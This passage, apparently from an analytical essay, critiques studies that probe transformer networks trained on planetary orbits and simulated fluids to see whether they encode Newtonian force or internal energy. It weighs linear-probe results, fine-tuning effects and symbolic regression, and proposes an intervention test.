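Planet mass does not affect the test on our solar system, because Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. But the scaling also removes most of the dependence on distance. The Sun's pull on the Earth varies by only about 7% over a year, so the target is nearly an arrow of fixed length pointing at the Sun. This makes it a weak test of the inverse-square law, but the network's failure does show that, after fine-tuning, it could not extend a simple function of position from ten or fewer labels per planet.

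In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) give the extreme case. If a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, a force that falls with the square of the distance and a force that grows in proportion to the distance can produce exactly the same motion, so no recording, however long or precise, can distinguish them. Releasing the planet from rest at a distance of 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration would be 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. The ellipses in the orbit network's training data also separate the two laws, but the nearly circular orbits used to fine-tune it on our solar system barely do.

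### When a linear probe can read the force

In Liu and colleagues' data every star pulls equally hard, so the force on a planet, per unit of its mass, depends only on its last position. All their networks receive that position, and a flexible probe could calculate the force from it directly. A linear probe could not, because the force rises steeply near the star. For orbits like theirs, I estimate

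 that a linear probe on the last position alone would have an R² below 0.1. The layers in between therefore probably did some of the work.

Liu and colleagues report the best R² from many layers and no score for a network with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the probe's accuracy came from training. A wide layer of random units computes many nonlinear functions of the position, and a linear probe may combine them into a good approximation of the force.

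The force may also be readable as a by-product of the forecast. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + FΔt²

where F is the force per unit mass. This makes F a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe can therefore read it from any hidden state that contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, however the network made that prediction. For a circular orbit of radius 1 in Liu and colleagues' data, the formula is accurate to 0.3%. It cannot explain the whole R² of 0.999, because it fails on their tightest and most elongated orbits. There, a planet can move almost five times its closest distance from the star in a single step.

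The same formula suggests why a network with binned coordinates might learn to fit ellipses. For the Earth at weekly intervals, FΔt² is about 0.015 AU, roughly the width of one bin. For a planet ten times as far from the Sun, it is a hundredth as large. Two or three binned positions contain almost no information about such a small change, so the network has to use a longer stretch of the orbit.

But coordinate bins cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' own network with continuous coordinates and 100 positions still had an R² of only about 0.9 for force. Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91, or 0.83 when squared, in a repeat of the original experiment. The two results are similar, but Internò and colleagues count theirs as a recovery of the force, while Liu and colleagues classify their network as Keplerian. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Newtonian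 network encoded the ellipse and the Keplerian network encoded the force, each with an R² of about 0.9, so a score at that level is poor evidence about which method a network uses.

Symbolic regression on the frozen probe's output gives only weak support for Newton's law. The simplest formula that Internò and colleagues list is

F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16)

which rises with distance when it should fall. Their preferred formula adds 0.1/r² to a sine term, which they describe as residual noise. The probe also did badly on some real planets. Its correlation with the true force was only about 0.4 for Venus, and its average error for Uranus was about 70%.

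### What fine-tuning damages

The drop from 0.91 to 0.05 may have several causes besides damage to the hidden states. Internò and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, while the original training data covered a wide range. They list 10,000 examples for training their probe, apparently from that wider range. If so, their probe had better labels as well as an undamaged network.

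They also fine-tuned with a learning rate, or step size, of 0.001. Vafa and colleagues had tried rates up to 0.0005 and chosen 0.0002 for the force vectors. Larger steps change a network more, so fine-tuning may have done more damage in the repeat than in the original experiment.

Fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the earlier layers intact, and the correlation was still just 0.65, so damage to the earlier layers cannot explain the drop. The narrow labels or the choice of layer might explain it, since Internò and colleagues probed the layer where the force was easiest to read. They chose that layer by its performance on the test systems, which slightly favours the probe.

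A fairer comparison would give the probe and the fine-tuned network the same labels, and use the learning rate that works best on separate systems. If fine-tuning still failed, that would show that the network did not readily generalize the force from those labels, which matters to anyone who hopes to adapt it to new tasks. The original network could still have represented the force.

### Energy in simulated fluids

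Fine-tuning can also make a network's original hidden states look more informative than they were. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predict how simulated fluids move, including the gas in a supernova explosion. These networks predicted the supernova poorly, and linear probes on their frozen hidden states failed to recover the gas's total internal energy (its heat content), with an average error of about 140%. After fine-tuning on energy labels, the error fell to 18% and the correlation with the true energy rose from 0.21 to 0.71. The fine-tuned network must have learned much of how to estimate energy from the labels, using the pressure, density and temperature in its input. The improvement was unstable, with a reported spread of 18.5 percentage points around the 18% error.

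The proper comparison is with a network that starts from random weights and receives the same fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues made that comparison for Othello but do not report one for force.

Internò and colleagues present two other fluids as successes for the frozen probe. In a turbulent layer of gas, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy, and symbolic regression turned it into E ≈ 1.48P, where P is the pressure (the correct formula is E = 1.5P). But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the probe needed only a copy of the pressure, summed over the whole area. The result is evidence that the network encodes pressure, but it doesn't show that the network computed energy.

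A linear probe on the raw input reached a correlation of only 0.32, though it should have been almost perfect here. This is probably because it had to fit tens of thousands of weights, one for every quantity at every point of the grid. The probe on the hidden states used the same weights at every point and added up the results. With that design, the raw-input probe would need only a weight of 1.5 on the pressure.

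The other fluid was the outer envelope of a red supergiant star. The frozen probe reached a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.25 for the raw input, and symbolic regression gave

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv²

where ρ is the density and v is the speed towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for the movement of the gas. But internal energy does not include the energy of that movement, so the term may instead be a correlated feature that the probe picked up. Pressure was an input here too, and the raw-input baseline had the same weakness.

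### Later tests of the orbit networks

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers of almost the same size on 100,000 two-body systems. They froze four versions that predict a planet's motion relative to its star, fitted linear probes for acceleration, and tested the probes on 100 other systems. The probes' squared errors were about 99% of the error from always predicting zero acceleration. The average cosine between the predicted and true directions was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect and random directions would average 0.

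These results conflict with the correlation of 0.91, but Christou and colleagues used a hundredth as many training systems and encoded the coordinates differently. The accelerations in their data can also differ by a factor of about a million, so a few close pairs may dominate the squared error and distort the fit. Still, their results show that a transformer can forecast orbits even when a linear probe can't easily recover acceleration from it.

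Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned several networks on 25 force labels per orbit. The average direction cosine was 0.34 for the ordinary network and 0.54 for a network that predicted relative motion and had also trained to predict how its hidden state for each body would change from one moment to the next. Neither network had trained on forces before fine-tuning. How well fine-tuning works therefore depends partly on how the earlier training organised the hidden states. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

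Christou and colleagues also ran a useful control for force directions. On an elongated orbit, a planet spends most of its time on one side of the star, so a single fixed direction is often roughly right. For one such orbit, they took networks trained on force labels and replaced each network's predictions with its average force. The direction cosine rose slightly, from 0.373 to 0.388. They had picked this orbit after seeing the results, so it is an example rather than a typical case, but it shows that a network can get a positive direction score without tracking the planet. The direction of the force also does not depend on either mass, so even a perfect score would leave most of Newton's law untested.

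### The missing edit

None of these studies appears to have edited the decoded force and checked whether the predicted orbit changed. In Liu and colleagues' two-position network, which uses a time step of 0.2, raising the horizontal force by 0.5 should move the next position by about 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 in the same direction, at least where the planet is moving slowly enough for the formula to hold. If the 100-position network extends an ellipse, the same edit should have little effect, but changing the decoded size of the ellipse should alter the rest of the path.

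The edit would have to leave the decoded position unchanged. Position determines force in these data, so an edit that moved the planet closer to the star would change the forecast even in a network that never computes force. Keeping the position fixed creates a combination of position and force that no real orbit produces, like the impossible boards in Othello. If the forecast still shifted by the predicted amount, that would be strong evidence that the network uses the force.
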